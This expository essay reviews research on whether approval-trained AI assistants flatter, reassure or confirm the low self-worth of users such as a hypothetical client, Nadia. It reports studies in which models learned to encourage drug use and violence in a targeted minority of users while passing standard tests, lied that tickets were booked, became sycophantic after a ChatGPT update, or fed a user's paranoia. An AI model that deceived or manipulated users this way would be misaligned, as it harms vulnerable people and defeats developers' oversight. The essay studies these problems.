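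Their study had no therapists for comparison, but in 2025 Scholich and colleagues asked 17 therapists to reply to two invented scenarios and put the same scenarios to three chatbots. The therapists more often invited the client to say more, while the chatbots more often gave reassurance, affirmation, information and suggestions. Inviting someone to say more is only the beginning of Socratic questioning, so this doesn't show how often therapists or chatbots would question a belief. Two scenarios are also a small sample, and developers have since released newer models.

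The chatbots' habits probably come from how developers train and instruct them. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)* describes a tool built to hold Socratic dialogues with patients. CBT patients usually practise between sessions with worksheets, whose questions are the same whatever the patient writes, while a model can respond to the patient's answers. The 2024 paper is a plan for a feasibility study, so it doesn't show that patients benefit.

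### "Everyone would be better off without me at work"

Suppose Nadia says this to her therapist a week after the presentation. The therapist could say, "I'm sure they all think you're wonderful," but she has never met them, and Nadia will know it. If she says, "It must be hard to be the weak one on the team," she will sound sympathetic but will be agreeing that Nadia is the weak one. Even "I understand" is risky on its own, because Nadia can't tell what the therapist has understood.

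A better reply would be, "It sounds miserable to sit there all day thinking they want you gone. When you say better off without you, do you mean at work, or do you ever think people would be better off if you were dead?" The first sentence acknowledges Nadia's feeling and describes the belief as something she thinks. The question is needed because people thinking of suicide often say that others would be better off without them. If the answer is yes, her safety comes before any discussion of her job.

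Suppose Nadia says no, she only means work. The therapist can then ask, "What happened this week that made you think so?" Nadia says that two colleagues had to redo her slides. The therapist writes that down in her words and asks who else is on the team and what they did that week. Nadia remembers that Priya asked her to check a contract on Thursday. The therapist writes that down too, hands her the page and asks, "How does Thursday fit with 'everyone'?"

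"Priya was probably just busy," Nadia says.

The therapist shouldn't argue with Nadia. She could ask who Priya usually goes to when busy, or suggest that Nadia find out why Priya chose her. Nadia might end the hour with a belief as modest as "Priya trusts me with contracts, and my slides were a mess." If her colleagues really are tired of redoing her work, that wouldn't mean everyone would be better off without her, and the therapist can help her plan what to do about the slides.

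## Three predictions about assistants trained on approval

Suppose Nadia types "I am worthless" to an AI assistant. The reply she gets depends partly on which replies other people liked during its training. Swann and his critics were arguing about people, but each side's view also implies a prediction about the assistant's reply.

### From choices to habits

Developers show raters a message with two possible replies and record which one each rater prefers. They use these preferences to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any reply. Then they train the assistant to write replies that score highly, while limiting how far it drifts from the way it wrote before.

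*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is approval training with human raters.) In the usual formula, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If 60% of raters prefer the kinder of two replies, the odds are 3 to 2, or 1.5. In its idealised form, the last stage of training multiplies the odds that the assistant writes the kinder reply by 1.5 raised to some power, which is larger when developers train harder. An assistant that used to write the kinder reply half the time will write it 60% of the time if the power is 1, and 88% if the power is 5.

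Because training multiplies the odds of the responses raters prefer, a modest majority among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. But a response with odds of zero stays at zero, so training mostly amplifies what the assistant already writes occasionally.

Developers also train assistants on criteria other than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe alongside whether users like them. How much an assistant learns to please people depends on how much weight its developer gives each criterion.

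### Assistants will confirm low self-worth

If Swann is right, people who think they are worthless will prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their choices will teach assistants to agree. The best evidence for this preference comes from Giesler's experiment, in which 82% of the depressed participants chose the unfavourable profile. People who tell a chatbot that they are worthless probably resemble those participants more than they resemble the average student. Preference data also come from forced choices, where people show more self-verification than they do in ratings.

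An assistant also removes the risk of rejection, which Kwang and Swann think discourages people from seeking confirmation. It will keep talking to Nadia even if it agrees with her negative view of herself.

When a user criticizes herself, hardly anyone would pick a reply that said "Yes, you are," and assistants so rarely write one that training has little to reinforce. Training is more likely to reinforce a reply like "It must be exhausting to keep letting people down," which sounds sympathetic but implies that she does.

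However, an assistant lacks much of what makes the critics in the experiments attractive. Nadia can't disappoint it, so she has little practical reason to correct its opinion of her. The critics also seemed perceptive because they had supposedly read a questionnaire and reached their own judgment. An assistant shows no insight by agreeing with what she has just typed. If she still prefers its agreement, she must either mistake that agreement for understanding or want confirmation for its own sake, which is the most disputed part of Swann's theory.

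### Assistants will flatter and reassure everyone

The rival prediction is based on the fact that most people think fairly well of themselves and enjoy praise, while criticism hurts even those who believe it. This could push the assistant toward praise even if raters don't want praise themselves, because a stranger who reads "I am worthless" and has to choose between two replies will probably pick the kinder one out of decency.

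People tend to like assistants that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated affirming replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, and said they were 13% more likely to use the affirming model again for similar questions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant less respectful than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47 on a five-point scale).

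*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

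These results are weaker evidence against Swann than they seem. "It understood me best" is close to what people in his experiments said about their critics. For people who think well of themselves, an affirming reply is both praise and confirmation.

People also like validation only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that participants viewed replies more favorably as they moved from critical to neutral or affirming, but less favorably once they became sycophantic. Participants found the affirming replies, which were supportive but balanced, the warmest. If most raters are like these participants, approval training should produce measured reassurance rather than unlimited flattery.

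### Assistants will match their answers to each user

Users like different kinds of replies, so an assistant that can tell users apart can win more approval by giving each the kind they like. It might tell a confident user that his business plan is brilliant and agree with Nadia that hers is hopeless.

The strongest case for this comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement in harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the models learned to identify those users from cues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. Because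 other models played the users, the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how many real people would reward bad advice.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. It often has a good deal of information about a user, because many assistants now keep notes on users or consult earlier conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links such memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by about 7 percentage points on average.

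But an assistant that knows more about a user won't necessarily agree with her more. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of the nine models gave more emotional validation when they had information about the user. But with that information, the models accepted people's framing of a problem less often when asked for open-ended personal advice. An assistant with a long memory of Nadia might therefore be gentler about her feelings and still question her belief that she is worthless.

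### The same message with different raters

An invented example shows how all three predictions could follow from the same preferences. Suppose raters choose between two replies to "I am worthless", one that confirms the belief and one that reassures. Suppose 65% of people with negative self-views prefer the confirming reply, compared with 20% of other people. These figures are fairly close to those for people with low and high self-esteem in Giesler's experiment, although its participants chose a profile to read rather than a reply to their own message.

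If the raters are strangers and 20% of them have negative self-views, the confirming reply wins 0.20 × 65% + 0.80 × 20% = 29% of the comparisons, so training favours reassurance. If the raters are the people who wrote the message and 80% of them believe what they wrote, the confirming reply wins 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 20% = 56%. If the assistant can recognise the users who believe what they wrote, the confirming reply wins 65% of the comparisons those users rate.

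Suppose the assistant gave the confirming reply 10% of the time before training. The last two columns apply the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with a power of 1 for light training and 5 for heavy training.

| Whose choices count | Confirming reply wins | Assistant confirms after light training | Assistant confirms after heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 29% | 4% | 0.1% |
| People who wrote the message | 56% | 12% | 27% |
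| Those of them who believe it, once recognised | 65% | 17% | 71% |

Under heavy training, even the move from 56% to 65% takes the assistant from confirming the belief about a quarter of the time to confirming it most of the time.

Telling users apart also wins more approval overall. An assistant that confirmed the belief for everyone who wrote the message would give the preferred reply in 56% of cases. If it instead reassured the 20% who didn't really hold the belief, perhaps because they had just had a bad day, it would please 80% of them, and its overall approval would rise to 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 80% = 68%. A developer who looked only at approval would see this as an improvement.

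With strangers as raters, the confirming reply would win only if more than two-thirds of the raters had negative self-views. That is unlikely, because about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. So a developer who used only independent raters would probably never see a problem with confirming replies.

The example depends most on the assumption that 65% of people with negative self-views prefer the confirming reply. If only 45% did, that reply would lose in every row, because most people in each group would prefer reassurance. Many of the experiments show only that people with negative self-views have a weaker preference for reassurance than others do, which is not enough to make an assistant confirm their beliefs.

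The reward model doesn't represent the differences between raters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training combines the preferences of such groups by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often it beats the alternatives on average. The losing reply's score doesn't show that a separate group of raters wanted it. They propose reward models that can detect this kind of disagreement, which would at least show a developer that raters were split over how to answer Nadia.

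### Whose approval, when, and what the assistant knows

Developers decide whose approval to collect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own messages, because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, and independent raters often don't share the user's beliefs. Their argument concerns false factual claims, but it applies at least as well to beliefs about oneself. Nadia may be sure she is worthless, but few strangers would agree. Preference datasets already differ in who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe one rated by real users, one by crowdworkers playing the part of the user, and one by annotators from several countries.

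In Swann's experiments, people with negative self-views chose praise when they were rushed and criticism when they had time to think. Instant thumbs-up ratings may therefore favour reassuring replies, while considered comparisons may favour replies that confirm a negative self-view, but neither measures whether the reply helped.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings collected at the end of a turn reward whatever makes the conversation go smoothly, and train models to endorse what people say as if that were the same as supporting them. They want developers to offer a mode that is also trained on delayed outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. They admit such outcomes are hard to observe and give sparse feedback.

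Asking people later whether a conversation helped would not solve the problem. In the film experiment by Nils and Rimé, participants were poor judges of what had reduced their distress, even two days afterwards, so a developer would have to measure the distress itself.

An assistant doesn't need a stored profile to learn a lot about a user. It can do so from a message like "I am worthless", and it can learn more from a long conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop in which a chatbot validates a user's belief, the user states it more firmly, and the firmer statement shapes the next reply. They ran more than 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Each became more paranoid in response to the other. The researchers had instructed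 the chatbot to take on particular personas, some of them paranoid, so the simulation doesn't show how often a normal assistant would do this. But it suggests that an assistant could come to confirm Nadia's belief just by adapting to what she types, even if no rater rewarded it for that.

### Reassurance without fatigue

Training on strangers' choices favours reassurance, but reassurance can also do harm, as research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) shows. People with OCD have intrusive fears and perform rituals to relieve them, and one common ritual is asking somebody whether everything is all right.

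Suppose a man touches a door handle and fears he has caught a disease. The best-supported psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, has him touch the handle and then not wash his hands or ask anyone about it. He has to tolerate the doubt long enough to learn that nothing terrible happens. If his wife tells him he is fine, she ends the doubt before he can learn this, and he will need to ask again next time.

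If a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder keeps asking his wife for reassurance, she will eventually get tired of answering. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that this is useful, because relatives who tire, friends who push back and clinicians who set limits all restrict how much reassurance a patient can get. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour and as often as he likes. If the answer leaves doubt, he can rephrase the question until he gets an answer that fits his fear exactly. The paper compares this to herring gull chicks pecking harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one.

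A sycophantic assistant could also make the man's fear worse. If he asks whether he could have caught HIV from the handle, it may agree that there is something to worry about and list far-fetched ways he could have been infected, in a soothing tone.

Zaboski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn in treatment. A case report, *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes someone who relied on AI in this way, but a single case can't show that the AI made the anxiety worse. Zaboski and colleagues also don't think refusing to answer is always best. A person who never gets an answer from anyone isn't well placed to recover either.

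One of their examples of a ritual question is "Am I a bad person?", which a depressed person might ask too. In Coyne's cycle, a wife keeps asking her husband for comfort until he loses patience and rejects her. A chatbot would not lose patience, so it might spare her the rejection. But she asks again because she doesn't believe the answer, and she can easily dismiss a chatbot's answer by telling herself that it is nice to everyone. She could ask it every night for months. If she stops asking her friends, they will also lose the chance to notice how she is and to tell her something she finds more convincing.

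Preference data can't reveal this harm because a rater compares two replies to a single message, so the thirtieth reassurance looks as kind as the first.

### Measurements that would decide between the predictions

Researchers first need to measure raters' self-views, specifically whether they believe what the message says about them. Then they should look at what the raters who believe it choose, not just how their choices differ from other people's.

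| What researchers measure | If assistants confirm low self-worth | If they flatter and reassure everyone | If they match each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of people who believe they are worthless | Most choose the confirming reply | Most choose the reassuring reply | Their choices differ from other people's |
| Confirming replies after training on choices by the message's writers | More than after training on strangers' choices | Few, whoever the raters are | More, but only for users who seem to want them |
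| Replies to the same message when it comes with a self-critical or a confident user profile | Confirming with both | Reassuring with both | Confirming with the self-critical profile only |

If people who believe they are worthless turn out to prefer reassurance, a model that gives each user the kind of reply they prefer would answer Nadia the same way as a model that reassures everyone. Researchers could then tell the two apart only by looking at which replies different kinds of users choose for other messages. They should also test each model before and after approval training, since it may have learned to confirm users' views of themselves from its original training text.

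Raters should have more options than confirmation and reassurance, because the best reply may be neither. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to people with eating disorders, rates replies that agree with a distorted belief as high risk and generic reassurance that ignores what the person said as medium risk. Low-risk replies acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the belief, and gently offer another way of seeing things.

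People may well choose that kind of reply. In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), people who had described a negative thought chose among several reframings. They picked highly empathic ones 39.7% of the time and less empathic ones 25.5%, and they also preferred specific ones. All the options were reframings, so the study doesn't show whether people with firmly negative self-views would choose a reframing over a reply that agreed with them.

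To find out whether reassurance does harm, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Zaboski and colleagues suggest recording how fast each answer comes, how little it hedges, how closely it fits the particular fear, and how often the person returns to the same worry. They also propose varying these properties while keeping the source the same, to check whether any harm comes from the kind of answer or from a machine giving it. For Nadia, researchers would similarly record how many times she asks and how strongly she believes she is worthless a week later.

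## What preference data and training experiments show

The evidence on the three predictions is indirect. Researchers have checked which replies raters chose in existing preference data, trained models on ratings or to be warm, and given already trained models information about the user. None of these studies specifically recruited people with negative self-views.

### A slight preference for agreement

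Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user's claim doesn't warrant agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore used a language model to rate how well supported each user's claim was, then to score each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). In October 2026 they reported grading 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, each containing a claim by the user.

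Crowdworkers playing the user rated the replies in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and real users rated those in Chatbot Arena. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, so each choice gives three comparisons.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
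| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. In all three datasets, raters preferred the reply that agreed more only slightly more often than the one that agreed less.

Training can amplify a slight preference among raters for agreeable replies. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. If an assistant wrote the more agreeable reply half the time before training, the formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts that heavy training (an exponent of 5 in the formula) would raise that to 86% with preferences like those in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and to 62% with preferences like those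 in Community Alignment. Real training wouldn't follow agreeableness so closely, since raters also care about accuracy and other qualities.

Much of the lean toward agreement was also reasonable. When users made sound factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and preferred replies were less likely to contradict users who were right. They were only slightly more likely to agree when they shouldn't have, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Even so, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could learn from this to treat agreement as good in general. It might then agree with Nadia that she is worthless even though no rater had rewarded that. The researchers didn't train a model on the three datasets, so they can't say whether this happens.

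Users' own votes may be riskier data. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits Shapira's conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages. But the datasets differ in their messages as well as their raters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

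The grader is another source of doubt. When the researchers repeated the work with two other models as graders, any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply agreed more in only 54% to 61% of cases. The overall margins stayed positive with every grader, but results for small subsets of the data are less certain.

### Unsupported beliefs about oneself

The most relevant comparisons are between replies to messages in which users say something unsupported about themselves. Only Community Alignment had more than 100 of these, and in them raters chose the less agreeable reply more often than the more agreeable one (a margin of −7.7).

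This may be weaker evidence against the prediction that assistants will confirm low self-worth than it appears, because the category doesn't separate self-criticism from self-praise. It covers beliefs about oneself that are "inflated, diminished, or disconnected from reality", so it groups "I'm the best programmer at my company" with "I'm the worst programmer at my company".

The meaning of the −7.7 margin depends on how many of these users were boasting and how many were running themselves down. If most were boasting, raters disliked flattery, which counts against the prediction that assistants will flatter everyone. If most were running themselves down, raters preferred responses that contradicted them, which supports that prediction. The average could also hide a preference for confirming low self-worth. With equal numbers of each, a margin of +10 on self-criticism and −25.4 on self-praise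 would average −7.7, and so would the reverse.

The result may also be a fluke. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that the subset has more than 100 comparisons, and if the number is close to 100, a margin of −7.7 could easily arise by chance. Among American raters, the margin was −14.2 where the evidence on a user's belief about themselves was mixed, but this rests on 267 comparisons from about 89 choices. Where nobody could check the belief, the margin was +0.3 across 1,176 comparisons, so these raters had no preference either way.

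"I am worthless" is probably a belief that nobody can check. Users who write it may also not want to argue, and that seems to matter. For uncheckable claims of every kind from users who were upset or had made up their minds, the margin was +17.2 in Chatbot Arena, +5.6 in HH-RLHF and −1.4 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure is the best hint in these data that distressed users might reward an assistant for agreeing with them. But the group also includes people complaining that their boss shouted at them, and sympathy is a good reply to that.

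Researchers could answer part of this question with little work. About 37% of the graded Community Alignment examples, or roughly 4,000, include a belief about the user. Sorting these into self-criticism and self-praise would show which replies raters in general prefer for each.

### Approval of users' conduct

Raters in these datasets were often judging replies to questions that meant little to them. People may want agreement more when the conversation is about something they have done. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers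 were, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic replies felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They still preferred these replies and trusted the assistant more. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a person wrote the reply reliably changed how much it swayed them.

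This is good evidence that people like an assistant to approve of their conduct, and it supports the prediction that approval training produces flattery. It doesn't show whether people like an assistant to agree with their self-criticism, because Cheng and colleagues measured how often replies endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They count "You did what's right for you" as sycophantic even when it contradicts a user who has just said "I think I did something wrong". By the same reasoning, telling Nadia that she is wonderful would count as sycophantic, and agreeing that she is worthless probably wouldn't.

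The results held when the researchers controlled for participants' personalities. Even so, someone who is convinced that he isn't a good person may want to hear that he was right to shout at his brother without wanting to hear that he is good.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In November 2024 Williams and colleagues published their simulation, in which models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it, even when those users were only 2% of the total. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and almost always gave sensible answers. After a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings, the model encouraged drug use, violence and theft.

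Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked in some settings and backfired in others. In one case where it backfired, an assistant had learned to lie to users that it had booked their tickets. With the filter in place, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling.

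The model that misled only 2% of users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

The simulated users rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, not agreement that they were worthless. But an assistant can learn to treat a group of users differently if they reward a certain reply and some clue identifies them. If a few per cent of real users reward an assistant for confirming their low self-worth, the same process could teach it to do this for them and reassure everyone else. Swann and his critics disagree about whether such users exist, and a simulation can't show who is right.

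Five months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the product's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote that the updated model had tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had also changed memory and how recent the data were. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It can't say how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on users' approval.

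It does show how approval can mislead a developer. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users like the model.

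The phrase "reinforcing negative emotions" comes closest to what Swann's theory predicts. But a model can make someone's despair worse without agreeing that they deserve it, for instance by spending an hour discussing how awful everything is, as co-ruminating friends do. OpenAI gives no examples, and "validating doubts" could mean agreeing with a man's suspicions about his wife as easily as with his doubts about himself. The episode supports the prediction that approval training makes assistants eager to please, and it shows that this eagerness can lead to more harmful behavior than praise.

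In an earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people a week. That is a reasonable argument for adapting the assistant to each user, but adapting to each user's approval is also what went wrong in Williams's simulation.

### Training for support and warmth

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that scores replies according to written instructions, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could teach sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to do so, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had another model write a rubric for each. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric and with an opposite version that played the value down.

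The researchers tested the trained models on messages containing claims that call for correction or some other caution. Models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So the danger depends on how a rubric describes a value, and the researchers had deliberately looked for dangerous rubrics.

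The supportiveness rubric favours replies that encourage users and "validate their views". A reply can do both for a man who thinks his novel is a masterpiece, because agreeing with him also encourages him. But encouraging Nadia means disagreeing with her, and the rubric gives the judge no way to choose. The rubric for "narrative integrity", which produced the second-largest gap, is clearer but worse, because it penalises replies that question the user's account. A judge applying it would mark Ruth down for asking about the train.

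We probably can't learn much about users like Nadia from the test messages. The researchers wrote them around six kinds of social pressure, such as pressure from a user who claims his expertise extends to subjects he knows nothing about, or from one who prides himself on being rational. None of the six involves a user with a low opinion of herself.

Training models to be warm can have a similar effect, even without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote models' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals,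 especially when users were unhappy or mistaken.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether training itself had made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on curt, neutral versions of the same replies. These three did about as well as the original models or better.

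A warm assistant might still confirm Nadia's low opinion of herself. The false beliefs in this study were about facts, and self-criticism usually comes with factual claims. Suppose Nadia writes, "My manager walked out because my presentation was so bad. I'm useless." A warm assistant may tell her that she isn't useless and that everyone has bad days, but never ask whether the manager walked out because of her. It would then have contradicted her conclusion while accepting her evidence for it. Since the warm models were most prone to error with sad users, assistants seem more likely to confirm a low self-view this way than by openly agreeing with it. This is an inference from trivia and medical questions, however, and researchers would have to test it on messages like hers.

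A model can pick up a bleak outlook even if developers don't reward it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on everyday reactions written from a belief such as "I am worthless" also judged other people more in line with that belief.

### User profiles and memory

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of its users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of a user profile on 14 models from five developers. They wrote 3,298 messages as invented people. Each message contained a claim that the model shouldn't simply accept, and sometimes they put a one-paragraph description of the person before it.

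Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points from a starting rate of about 22%, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. For messages about users' beliefs about themselves, the rate rose by 6.0 points from 29.8%.

Giving the models a description of somebody else changed their rate of inappropriate agreement by only 0.35 points, so the effect depended on whose profile it was. A long run of maths, science and coding questions before the message lowered the rate by 1.5 points. A long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation was with a different person. Once a model had read a long conversation with the same person, adding the profile raised the rate by only another 1.8 points, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed most of what the profile contained.

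These figures probably overstate what happens in practice. The researchers wrote each message to suit its invented author, and real users' notes are patchier than a tidy paragraph. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which might have changed the results. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of a profile. Without one, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so developers' choices in building a model seem to matter more than whether it has a profile of the user.

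An assistant that matches its answers to each user must agree most with the users who want agreement, not just agree more often when it has a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could check this roughly because they had scored 949 of the invented people on how strongly their descriptions suggested a wish for agreement. Without profiles, the models agreed slightly less with the people who most wanted it, perhaps because of what those people's messages said. With profiles, that difference disappeared. The profiles therefore increased agreement slightly more for people who wanted it, but those people still got no more agreement than anyone else.

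That is weak support for the prediction that assistants will match their answers to each user. However, the models hadn't trained on these people's choices. In Williams's simulation, where the model had trained on its users' ratings, the matching was strong. Together, these results suggest that an assistant is more likely to learn whom to agree with from users' ratings than from their profiles.

Even then, what it would learn to tell Nadia depends on what people like her reward. A profile that described her as hard on herself might lead an assistant to agree with her self-criticism, or to take extra care to reassure her. We can't tell which from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figure for beliefs about oneself, because it combines agreement with self-criticism and agreement with self-praise, as does the −7.7.

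## How language models answer self-critical and hopeless users

People who tell a chatbot they are worthless usually do so in private, so researchers rarely see its replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, therefore had one language model play a troubled user while another answered. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want from the conversation. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A third model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

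One of the invented users resembles Nadia on a bad night. The researchers told the model playing this user to express hopelessness and a sense of being a burden. They also told it to push the chatbot towards agreeing that nothing would improve and that she only made things worse for others, without saying that she wanted agreement.

### When agreeing sounds kind

The chatbots answered depressed users better than users with psychosis or mania and worse than users with OCD. Their answers to users of all kinds who wanted a belief confirmed also ranked in the middle. The chatbots did particularly badly with depressed users who romanticised their suffering, played down their symptoms or treated the chatbot as their only real friend.

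In those three cases, the chatbot can sound kind while agreeing with the user, by saying that pain has made her deep, that nothing much is wrong, or that it will always be there for her. Agreeing that she is a burden would insult her. This fits better with the prediction that approval training teaches assistants to flatter and reassure than with the prediction that it teaches them to confirm low self-worth. But there were only 27 conversations for each of the 30 users, and the score covered anything the judge found worrying, not just agreement.

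The chatbots did best with users who mainly wanted reassurance. This doesn't rule out the harm that Zaboski and colleagues suspect reassurance causes, because that harm would take far longer than ten exchanges to appear.

Scores varied widely between chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. OpenAI's GPT-5 was second best at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 came last. Except for Grok, newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same developer. Developers have since replaced these models, and current ones may do better still if the trend has continued.

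Claude models also played the users and judged the conversations, which could have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rescored all the conversations and largely agreed with the Claude judge, so favouritism in the judging is unlikely to explain much. Claude may also push another Claude less effectively when it plays the user, and this is harder to rule out. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores come from different simulated users and judges.

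The researchers also asked 27 doctors to rate 375 single exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated .49 with the automated scores, and two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated only .41. The automated scores therefore matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's ratings did, but neither match was very close. Averages over hundreds of conversations are therefore more trustworthy than the score for one reply. None of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist.

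### How a conversation gets worse

The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, though more gradually with depressed users than with psychotic or manic ones. The judge scored each exchange separately, so a chatbot's early replies did not by themselves worsen its later scores.

The researchers had told the simulated users to keep pushing, however, so the replies may have got worse because the messages did. To check, they found the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and rewrote the user message just before it to be calmer. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower. So the chatbot was responding largely to the user's latest message, as it might with Nadia if her messages grew bleaker over an evening.

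A second test kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next five replies then scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original conversation, a small improvement that did not clearly shrink over those replies.

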